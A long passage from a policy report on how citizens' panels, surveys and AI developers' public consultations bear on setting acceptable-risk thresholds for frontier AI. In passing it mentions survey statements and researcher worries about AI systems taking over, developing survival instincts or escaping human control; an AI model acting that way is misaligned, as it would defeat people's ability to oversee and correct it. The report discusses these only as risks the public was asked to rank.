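Across the whole group, 61% did not change their answer. People who had known little about the subject raised their estimate most, by an average of 12 percentage points, and none of them lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight did not change their answer and two lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come to a talk about human extinction and already thought it about as likely as not, so their answers don't show what the general public thinks. But they are evidence that newcomers who hear mainly one side for an hour can change their estimate of a catastrophe considerably. The event also made the newcomers more confident in their estimates.

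The Belgian and Harvard organisers asked different questions of very different people, but both results could be explained by participants moving towards the views of the speakers they heard. Petit and Oleart found that the Belgian panel's first speakers mostly presented AI's potential in a positive light, and trust in AI rose. Participants' estimates of the chance of disaster rose at Harvard, where the main speaker expected disaster.

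The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a better design, with a control group. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated, while 273 and 67 others served as comparisons. If only the participants change their minds, events in the news can't be the reason. The subject was a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about things like jobs, housing and health care, so the exercise did not test how people judge catastrophic risk. A control group also doesn't separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing. To do that, researchers would need to give similar groups different speakers.

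### What lay people and AI researchers worry about

Most AI researchers have priorities similar to the panels', so the panels' neglect of severe risk may not show that lay people misunderstand the danger. In summer 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in 92 countries and compared their answers with British opinion polls from 2023. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that they had expected a wide gap, but both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The lists did not differ until fourth place, where researchers put a loss of social contact and the public put worse customer service.

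The two groups disagreed much more about the benefits.

| View | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI will not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

This gap matters for any risk threshold because people tolerate risks for their benefits. Two groups could agree on what might go wrong and how likely it is, and still want different limits. These figures suggest that the public would choose a stricter limit than AI researchers would. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from around the world while the public sample was British, though the team found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and elsewhere. Only about 8% of the researchers invited took part.

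The team also asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% other misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values and under control. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on the harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

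That conclusion is too strong for thresholds. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of researchers, may still name misinformation as the biggest worry because it is happening now. Those who chose malicious use may also include people who fear an engineered pandemic. Models have become far more capable since the summer of 2024, so researchers might answer differently today. A danger can also need a limit without being anyone's chief worry, just as the risk of a reactor accident needs a limit even if people worry more about their electricity bills.

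The survey suggests that the panels' priorities were not a sign of incompetence. Most specialists choose misinformation, misuse or jobs when they may name only one worry, so it is unsurprising that citizens asked a broad question about AI's future do much the same. To learn what citizens think about a pandemic threshold, organisers would have to ask about it. The industry chapter of the Royal Academy of Engineering's publication, however, argues that existential risks matter but "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence". Organisers who accept that will leave such risks off the agenda, and the panel's silence about them will look like a lack of interest.

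### Whether panels repeat what they are told

Petit and Oleart accuse the Belgian panel's organisers of "citizenwashing", or using citizens to make an existing policy look democratic. They report that the questions were based on the assumption that AI would develop further, and that the reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of DeepMind. The experts included no trade unions or critical digital rights groups. When a member pointed out that a discussion of AI in warfare had covered Ukraine but not Gaza, a moderator cut the comment short. Before the last weekend, the organisers changed the mix of speakers to "re-balance" the members' negative view of AI, which may partly explain the rise in trust they measured afterwards.

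The Swiss assembly gives further grounds for suspicion. It met at EPFL, heard an EPFL professor describe Swiss AI projects, and asked the government for lasting funding for AI research, citing as examples EPFL and Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped build. The assembly might have asked for the money anyway, since universities were the institutions that people in the earlier survey trusted most to develop AI responsibly (57%, against 10% for technology companies). Participants also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, although they couldn't easily have detected bias in what was left out.

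A briefing influences a panel most through the facts it supplies. The Belgian text repeats an International Monetary Fund forecast that 7% of jobs will disappear, and a claim that 14 billion views of one online video used as much energy as all Ghent's households use in a year. The members had no practical way to check either figure. A panel on biological risk would similarly depend on an estimate of how much a model helps a novice, and specialists disagree about that estimate.

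On questions of value, the Belgian members were more independent. They contradicted the AI Act on deepfakes weeks after the European Parliament had voted for it. Press Club Brussels described "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the Act, above all on deepfakes and the environment. The economic part of the text condemns monopolies, proposes a tax on profits from AI and calls a universal basic income a valid idea to explore, so Petit and Oleart are only partly fair in saying that calls for private investment and low taxes dominated it. The members admitted that they had not worked out a full position on the economy and asked for a separate panel on it. Some abstained or voted against particular messages, one because he felt he had not been able to contribute enough.

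The Citizens Foundation (2023) reports that 1,000 Americans ranked 136 statements about AI risk in a 2023 exercise run with OpenAI. Members of the public wrote only 44 of the statements, but those 44 included all of the top five.

Experience with other subjects also counts against the idea that members simply repeat what they hear. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar bodies worldwide and cite research suggesting that they reduce polarisation and produce well-reasoned recommendations. Most of these writers work for DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies. France's climate convention of 2019 provides more specific evidence. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, reports that its 150 members sometimes felt that experts were steering them, especially when the advice conflicted with their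 own priorities. They still produced 149 proposals, and the government later weakened several of them, which suggests that the members had not just repeated official views.

The French convention dealt with a subject as technical as many AI thresholds, but its members worked out how to meet an emissions target that the government had already set. A panel on AI thresholds would instead choose the limit itself, and engineers would have to work out how to stay within it.

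## How much AI risk people say they would accept

Some researchers have asked the public about limits for AI risk, though citizens' panels have not yet chosen one. In late 2025, a team at the University of Queensland presented 933 Australians with specific probabilities of an AI catastrophe and asked what trade-offs they would accept. Such questions are rare. Most AI polls measure how worried people are or whether they want more regulation, which doesn't show how much danger they would tolerate.

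### Two ways to find out what people accept

Starr, a nuclear engineer, wanted society to decide how much risk to accept, and he tried to infer its answer from people's behaviour, a method economists call revealed preference. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing and using electric power. He compared these with the activities' benefits, which he measured roughly by what participants spent on a voluntary activity or what an involuntary one added to their income. For similar benefits, people accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they had chosen as from those imposed on them. The risk they accepted also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they accepted about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

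Revealed preference assumes that people knew the risks and could have chosen something safer. It works especially badly for AI catastrophes, because someone who closes a ChatGPT account is just as exposed to an AI-assisted epidemic as before. Continued use is therefore almost no evidence of how much of that risk people accept. The specialists whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed also showed little enthusiasm for using revealed preference to set AI limits.

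For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues used the stated-preference method, which means asking people directly what risks they would accept. Their 76 participants, from Eugene, Oregon, were all members of the League of Women Voters or their spouses. They considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, and said whether each was safe enough or how many times safer it should be. Participants wanted most of the activities and technologies to be safer, which undermines Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. They tolerated more risk when an activity was voluntary, familiar or under their own control. Hazards differed mainly in how much people dreaded them and in how new and poorly understood they were. Nuclear power rated high on both, and frontier AI probably would too.

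### What Australians said

The Queensland team's Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) used stated preferences. The psychologist Michael Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports three results that bear on acceptable risk:

- 94% expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Delays of 50 years also had majority support.
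- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Noetel's article paraphrases these questions and does not explain how the team chose its respondents. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the full technical report to November 26, 2025. For the survey's first round, in early 2024, the team recruited 1,141 adults from an online panel, with quotas for gender, age and state, and adjusted the results to match the census. If the 2025 sample was similar, random error would be about 3 percentage points either way on a result near 50%, so "half" could be a small majority or a small minority of Australians.

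The missing wording matters most for the aviation question. "Safety standards" could mean a death rate or the procedures regulators apply to aircraft, such as certification before use and an investigation after every crash. Someone who wanted AI companies to face similar procedures could have agreed without having any probability in mind.

A regulator trying to infer the public's limit would also get very different numbers depending on which of the two questions it used. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of respondents expected AI to be as safe as flying but did not rule out a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for large benefits. These answers may be consistent, because only the second question offered benefits in exchange for risk.

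Half the respondents refused to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for another 20 years of life for everyone. If the catastrophe is human extinction and the 8 billion people alive have 40 more years to live on average, the expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion × 40, or 3.2 billion years of life. The extra 20 years would add 160 billion, fifty times as much. Those who refused may have had reasons that a calculation of expected deaths leaves out, such as concern for future generations, objections to gambling with other people's lives, or doubt that anyone could deliver the benefits.

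### Where the factor of 4,000 comes from

Noetel writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation according to expert assessments, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. For commercial aviation, he gives a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year, which are consistent if passengers make about 4.5 billion journeys a year. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, which roughly matches his image of five Dreamliners crashing every day.

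He does not show how he calculated those deaths from the forecasts. But he cites estimates of 2% to 12% for a catastrophe by 2100, which match the results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe and, separately, the chance of extinction.

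The following reconstruction assumes a population of 8 billion, a period of 75 years and exactly 800 million deaths in any catastrophe short of extinction.

| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, including extinction | 2.13% | 12% |
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
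| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths | 3,900 | 28,000 |

For the superforecasters, the expected deaths are:

(0.0213 − 0.0038) × 800 million + 0.0038 × 8 billion ≈ 44 million

Both multiples are close to the ones Noetel published, so he probably used a similar method. More than two-thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance they gave to extinction. If they had said 0.1%, their multiple would be about 2,200, so the result depends heavily on how well people can forecast something that has never happened.

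### What the aviation comparison hides

Flying kills some people in most years, but the forecast AI deaths come almost entirely from a catastrophe that will probably not occur. The superforecasters' figures imply about a 98% chance that AI causes no such catastrophe by 2100. A regulator who compared actual deaths would therefore find that flying killed more people than AI every year, unless a catastrophe occurred and killed 800 million.

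The average also leaves out the chance to correct a mistake. If five airliners crashed tomorrow, governments would ground the fleet, and the yearly toll would never reach 600,000. An AI catastrophe might give no comparable warning. People could reasonably consider it worse than a steady series of accidents with the same expected deaths. British and Dutch regulators make a similar judgment when they set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. In that respect, a factor of 4,000 may understate the difference.

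Changing the benchmark has a much larger effect. By the reconstruction's count of expected deaths, AI is 4,000 times as dangerous as flying but only half as dangerous as road travel, which kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Noetel's team had a reason to choose aviation, which is a respected example of safety regulation, but aviation's safety record shows what a well-regulated industry has achieved, not the most risk that people would tolerate.

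The definition of a catastrophe matters too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 experts described earlier, covers the period to 2030 and counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths. The experts gave five kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. A 10% chance of exactly a million deaths in five years averages 20,000 deaths a year, about 130 times the toll from aviation. But an event could also qualify by causing financial losses without killing anyone, and one of the five risks, inequality and unemployment, has no equivalent in a count of air crash deaths.

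The tournament's forecasts also date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT changed many people's expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters considered specific scenarios of AI progress. The institute wanted to at least partly identify how much risk rapid near-term progress would add. That estimate would be more useful for setting a capability threshold than a total for all AI until 2100, because a regulator can't work out from the total how much danger one new model adds.

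### What other polls measured

Australians may be unusually worried about AI, so a limit based on SARA might be stricter than people elsewhere would choose. In a November 2026 survey by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, 65% of respondents said AI's potential risks outweighed its potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) also reports that a Pew survey of more than 30 countries earlier in the year found Australians among the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI.

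Recent surveys from other countries do not settle this because they asked about different things. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an academic survey published in July, asked people to rate AI from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" and to say whether it required regulation. Someone could give the highest score on both questions without having any limit in mind. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most of the 1,007 likely American voters surveyed favoured measures for safe deployment over either an outright ban or no rules. This shows which policy they preferred, but not how safe they thought a model should be before a company may deploy it.

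An earlier American poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Respondents did not have to say what would count as proof. Some may have wanted no risk at all, while others may have been satisfied with the kind of trials a new medicine goes through.

Researchers have measured acceptance more directly for everyday uses of AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) described a future in which people use generative AI to resolve legal conflicts, asked respondents how acceptable the risk was and had them explain the trade-off. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the risks 3.02 for severity and 3.62 for magnitude, which is roughly how many people they would affect. These risks were tangible but not devastating, so the ratings cannot simply be applied to a pandemic.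 But the written explanations show whether someone accepts a risk because it seems small or because the benefit seems large, which SARA's percentages do not make clear.

*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites German data on 71 AI scenarios in which perceived benefits shaped overall acceptance more than perceived risks did. If that also holds for frontier models, the risk people would accept would depend on the benefit they expected, such as a cancer treatment or a slightly better search engine, and a poll that asked only about danger could not find a fixed limit.

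### How well the answers hold up

Many people find it hard to distinguish small probabilities, as Sunstein's example of arsenic in drinking water showed, and some surveys do not include answers small enough to test whether they can. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider for the chance of human extinction that started at 0 and moved in steps of 1%. Respondents who believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 had to choose between 0 and 1%, which is a hundred times their estimate. SARA's questions used 5%, 1% and 0.5%, all far above the limits that nuclear regulators use.

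The response format can also change what people seem to believe. In spring 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults to describe the likelihood of extinction from AI in words, and estimated that 66% of the population thought it "not at all likely". In June it asked 2,407 adults to give the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage. The median was 15%, the mean was 26% and the most common answer was about 1%. Some people may have changed their minds between the polls, but the new format more likely explains such a large difference. A regulator that relied only on the first poll would have thought most of the public unconcerned.

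Question wording also affects AI researchers' answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median estimate of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general and 10% when it was about humans failing to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome, so the second estimate should have been no higher than the first. The researchers' forecasts in the aviation comparison may therefore be nearly as sensitive to wording as the public's answers.

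Some pollsters have tried to reduce such effects. In 2023 YouGov revised its questions so that respondents did not have to assume AI could end humanity. It listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, and did not ask people who called the outcome impossible how concerned they were.

The answer options in a poll can matter as much as the wording of the question. The Australian foundation Minderoo commissioned a poll that let people choose minimal, balanced or strict rules for AI. Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* reports that 36% chose strict rules and 53% balanced ones, but 69% supported strict regulation when they had only two options. SARA also offered only two options on one question, and 74% of respondents said they worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. That figure might have been much lower with a middle option.

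The trade-offs in all these surveys were hypothetical, so nobody who supported a ten-year delay had to give up a medicine, a job or a tool they used at work. SARA's respondents knew how much safer the delay would make them, but Noetel's account mentions no drawback except the wait. Support might fall if the question listed what people would go without, or rise if it described the catastrophe in more detail. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority might still oppose specific policies to reduce it.

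Respondents also answered alone and without a briefing. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), based on an online survey of 2,010 adults, found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. People can have a firm view on acceptable risk without knowing which agency deals with it. But a few hours or days of information can shift attitudes to AI considerably in either direction, as the Belgian panel and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* both showed. A threshold taken from a single survey might therefore no longer match respondents' views after they had discussed the subject.

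### What a regulator could use

The surveys still have some value. Support for delay in SARA is high enough that a majority would remain even after considerable error. If a quarter of the people who supported a ten-year wait had misunderstood the question and opposed it, 60% would still be in favour. A regulator could reasonably conclude that most Australians would accept slower progress for a large reduction in catastrophic risk. A developer that rejected a useful safeguard because it would take six months to install would then need a justification other than public impatience.

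The regulator could not conclude that the limit should be 1 in 30 million, because that figure is the airlines' record. It also could not conclude that any risk below 1% is acceptable, because 1% was just one of the probabilities the researchers offered. The 80% who preferred a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk may not find 0.5% acceptable either, because they were choosing the smaller of two risks.

A better survey could narrow the range. Researchers could offer half the respondents a delay that reduced the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and the other half a delay that reduced it from 0.05% to 0.005%. The first delay would prevent a hundred times as much expected harm. If both groups supported their delays equally, they would be responding to the tenfold reduction and paying little attention to the size of the risk. Researchers could also ask some respondents to compare AI with roads or nuclear plants instead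 of airliners, which would show how much the 94% depended on the benchmark.

Pictures can help people understand the numbers. In *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (2001), Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham found that people's willingness to pay for safety matched the size of a risk much more closely when they saw the risk as an array of dots. One coloured dot among 10,000 may mean more to a respondent than "0.01%". The survey should also state the benefits people would lose or postpone, and ask respondents for their reasons, as the researchers on legal AI did.

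Even then, a regulator would have to decide how to combine the answers. If half the population would accept a 1% risk in return for great benefits and the other half would refuse, an average means little, because a catastrophe would affect everyone. A citizens' assembly could hear from people on each side and look for a limit that most of them could accept. The survey would show its members how many of the public had refused the risk, and the written reasons would help them judge whether a smaller risk or a more trustworthy promise of benefits might change those people's minds.

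## Why developers asked the public about model behaviour and not about thresholds

AI developers could consult the public on a risk limit more easily than most regulators could, since they have the money, the users and their own research teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all run large public consultations, but they asked mainly how AI products should behave, such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice or how it should handle a political argument. The exercise closest to thresholds took place in June 2023, when 1,000 Americans ranked concerns about AI safety for OpenAI, but nobody asked them how much risk they would accept.

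### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. The suggested questions included when an assistant should offer emotional support and whether an image generator should vary the people it shows when asked for "a CEO". OpenAI said in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being.

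OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports the results of ten winning teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. One team worked with American participants on guidelines for divisive subjects such as vaccines, and every guideline won over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, so a risk limit based on an online sample might be too loose.

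OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people. It published a fuller survey in August 2025. For the survey, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

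The team used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher drafted the changes and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI's staff adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants.

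In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still listed collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company was investing in. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's forums involve more discussion. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps design them and recruits a representative sample in each country. According to Meta, participants study briefing materials, talk in groups of 8 to 10 on a platform with an AI moderator, and question experts. They answer a survey before and after.

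Meta's first forums, in 2022, dealt with climate misinformation and bullying in virtual worlds. In 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should interact with humans, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. A year later, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

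Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta for another forum on agents in November 2025, with 503 participants in India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical and financial ones. They were more open to independent agents if the user had to give final approval. They were willing to accept more risk if a particular safeguard was in place, and setting a capability threshold requires the same kind of judgement.

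As an example of a forum affecting a product, Meta cites "mute assist", a form of automatic speech detection that it offered creators after the forum on virtual worlds. Meta says findings on long-term questions may take time to influence decisions.

Meta considers a topic suitable for a forum if it is significant, involves hard trade-offs and affects a whole category of governance rather than a single product. A limit on AI-assisted pandemics would meet all three criteria.

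### From votes to a trained model

Anthropic went further than the other companies by training a model on rules that members of the public had written. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who mirrored the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants needed some familiarity with generative AI, because people in a pilot without that filter had submitted confused or off-topic statements. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Starting with 21 examples from the organisers, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project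 then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training could not satisfy, which left 275 statements.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score = share of group A agreeing × share of group B agreeing

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Since the larger group had nearly twice as many members, about three-quarters of all voters would agree, but the score would be only 0.38. The method therefore favours statements that both groups support over those that only have a majority of all voters.

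The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the "constitution" that Anthropic's staff wrote for its model Claude. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have narrowly missed it (0.72). They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result had 75 principles and the company's version had 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

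During training, a grader model compared pairs of answers to each prompt and chose the one that better fitted a principle. A second model was trained on those choices to predict the grader's preferences, and its predictions served as rewards for the chatbot. Anthropic trained another chatbot in the same way on its own constitution.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and the chatbot trained on it showed less bias than the company's in all nine categories tested. The two chatbots performed almost equally well in mathematics and language. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reported no significant difference in how helpful or harmless people found them. The later paper gives the company's version a lead of 22 points on harmlessness, which is only just statistically significant.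 A lead of that size means raters would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons.

Both chatbots were small research models. According to Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the project contributed one new principle to the commercial model's constitution, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, announced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). It is 79 pages long, according to the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Frazier writes that no formal democratic oversight shaped it.

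In December 2025 Anthropic's AI interviewer also asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears, as the company's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes. Anthropic uses such research to change Claude's behaviour, tests and products, according to its *Societal Impacts*. Such interviews can reveal what people fear, but users of a product are a poor sample of everyone a catastrophe could harm.

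The method behind the public constitution would also need a way to weigh principles against each other before anyone could use it to set a threshold. Huang and colleagues scored each principle separately and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. A person could agree both that AI should speed up medical research and that it should never help anyone make a virus. Someone choosing a threshold has to decide how much of the research benefit to give up to reduce the risk that AI helps make a virus.

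### The exercise on risk priorities

In the June 2023 exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project wanted to know which risks the American public would like researchers to measure and reduce. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) calls OpenAI a "committed audience", which meant that the company agreed to attend a roundtable and to consider and respond to the findings, but did not agree to adopt them.

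Participants completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure to make AI safe for the public. A website called All Our Ideas showed them two endings at a time, and they chose the one they preferred or added their own. The site scored each ending by its wins and losses. The highest score was 67, which means that people preferred that ending in roughly two out of three comparisons.

| Rank out of 136 | Statement, in brief | Score |
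|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand AI and do not rely on it too much | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | AI has fact-checking, detects hate speech and planned violence, and refuses harmful questions | 64 |
| 4 | People use AI to help and not to hurt | 64 |
| 134 | AI models are dangerous and need regulation like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| 135 | AI models are as free to speak as people are | 33 |
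| 136 | There are no regulations or disclaimers and AI can "run wild" | 20 |

The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, public understanding and governance had the highest average scores, followed by misuse and accuracy. "Advanced AI", which covered systems taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth overall and third among the categories of risk, so respondents gave the subject more attention than the citizens' panels in England, Belgium and Switzerland did. But the organisers had put the subject on the list themselves. They wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and a different selection might have changed the averages.

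This kind of ranking can't supply a threshold. Someone who prefers a statement about misinformation to one about takeover may think takeover is unlikely, regard preventing it as someone else's job, or find misinformation more urgent. They may also consider both risks intolerable. The low score for treating AI like nuclear weapons doesn't show that most people opposed it, because a statement can score low just by being less popular than the others.

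The organisers also removed proposals they thought nobody could act on, including one that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This was the strictest possible limit, and other participants could not vote on it. Removing it made sense in an exercise about what to measure, but an exercise about thresholds would have to include such a view.

Six participants later spoke with OpenAI at the roundtable. One compared AI to satellite navigation, which had stopped her memorising routes, and feared that people would similarly lose the ability to think critically. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies develop tests for overreliance, monitor models after release and share data on how people use them.

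OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and wrote a one-page response. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough testing and clearer explanation, and pointed to work it had already published, but it did not promise a particular test or set a date for one. That December, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which had thresholds for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, but not for overreliance, the public's first concern.

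### Why the companies stopped at behaviour

The companies have explained only parts of this pattern.

| Possible reason for asking about behaviour | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Researchers can compare versions of a model with and without a rule | OpenAI, as its reason for limiting the 2023 grants |
| Written preferences fit an existing training method | Anthropic and its partners, as their reason for using a constitution |
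| More consequential changes need further deliberation and expert advice | OpenAI, about changes to its Model Spec |
| Different documents deal with behaviour and dangerous capabilities | OpenAI, as a description and not as a reason |
| A behaviour is cheap to reverse, while a threshold can stop a launch | Inferred |
| Threshold decisions involve confidential test results | Inferred |
| Companies want to keep control of costly decisions | Inferred |

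The two research reasons explain why the companies began with behaviour. A team can test a rule about medical advice by training two models, showing both to users and seeing what changes. Nobody can run a similar experiment on a limit for pandemic risk. But a threshold is written in a company policy, so it requires no model training. The June 2023 exercise had already shown that a company could consult people on risk without producing a model.

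Mistakes in model behaviour are also easier to correct. One of Anthropic's early models in the constitution project answered "hey" by apologising for its harmful previous responses, and the researchers fixed this by giving harmlessness less weight in training. A threshold can have much larger consequences, as OpenAI found in August 2026 when it kept its largest planned training run on hold. That is a good reason for a company not to let the public *decide* a threshold, but a weaker reason not to ask for advice, which can't stop a launch.

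Confidentiality does not explain the lack of advice either. A company may need secret test results to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but people don't need those results to say how much risk they would tolerate. The Queensland researchers asked Australians that question without giving them access to a developer's data.

The teams are partly separate. OpenAI's chief executive decides on its capability thresholds, while a wider group of staff approves the Model Spec. OpenAI gave its Collective Alignment team the task of getting public input on behaviour, so the team had no obvious reason to ask about thresholds. But the company could have given it a broader task.

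Even within the Model Spec, the public has the least influence on the rules that most resemble thresholds. The document ranks instructions by authority, and users and developers can't override the hard rules at the top. As Lawfare notes, its red-line principles forbid models to help create cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the higher a rule ranked, the less likely the company was to adopt a change suggested by the public.

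This supports the idea that companies keep costly decisions for themselves, but caution about catastrophic misuse would lead to the same policy. OpenAI pointed out that people judging single answers might not consider whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. Companies also keep the final say on decisions that cost them little, such as a chatbot's tone, so a desire for control does not fully explain why they consulted people on some subjects and not others.

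Still, it is the best explanation for why developers have not asked the public for even non-binding advice on thresholds. If a representative panel recommended a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, journalists and regulators could hold the company to it. A simpler possibility is that the researchers worked on model behaviour, where their methods succeeded, and out of habit nobody extended those methods to thresholds. A company could show that habit was the reason by including a question about acceptable risk in its next survey.

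### Legitimacy and usable methods

Critics argue that such programmes let companies look democratic without giving up power. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) objects that a few private firms are writing the rules of a system through which citizens will read, deliberate and decide. Frazier uses the term "participation washing" for public engagement that becomes a token exercise. OpenAI named the same danger in its 2023 call for grants and asked applicants to guard against it.

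OpenAI wrote in 2025 that a key goal of collective alignment was to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models. But the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to make, and participants could neither approve the result nor appeal against it. OpenAI admitted that a largely automated process might not provide enough legitimacy. In 2023 it had also written that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", and had called its grants that year a step towards this. Its later surveys covered the Model Spec but not those deployment decisions.

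The organisers can reply that they never presented these exercises as public control. OpenAI said the grants were meant to complement government regulation, not to replace it, and that better methods mattered more than the particular answers. Others can now use those methods, since the grant teams had to publish their code and OpenAI released its survey data. Anthropic listed its doubtful decisions along with its results, and acknowledged, for instance, that using the same training prompts for both constitutions was probably a mistake.

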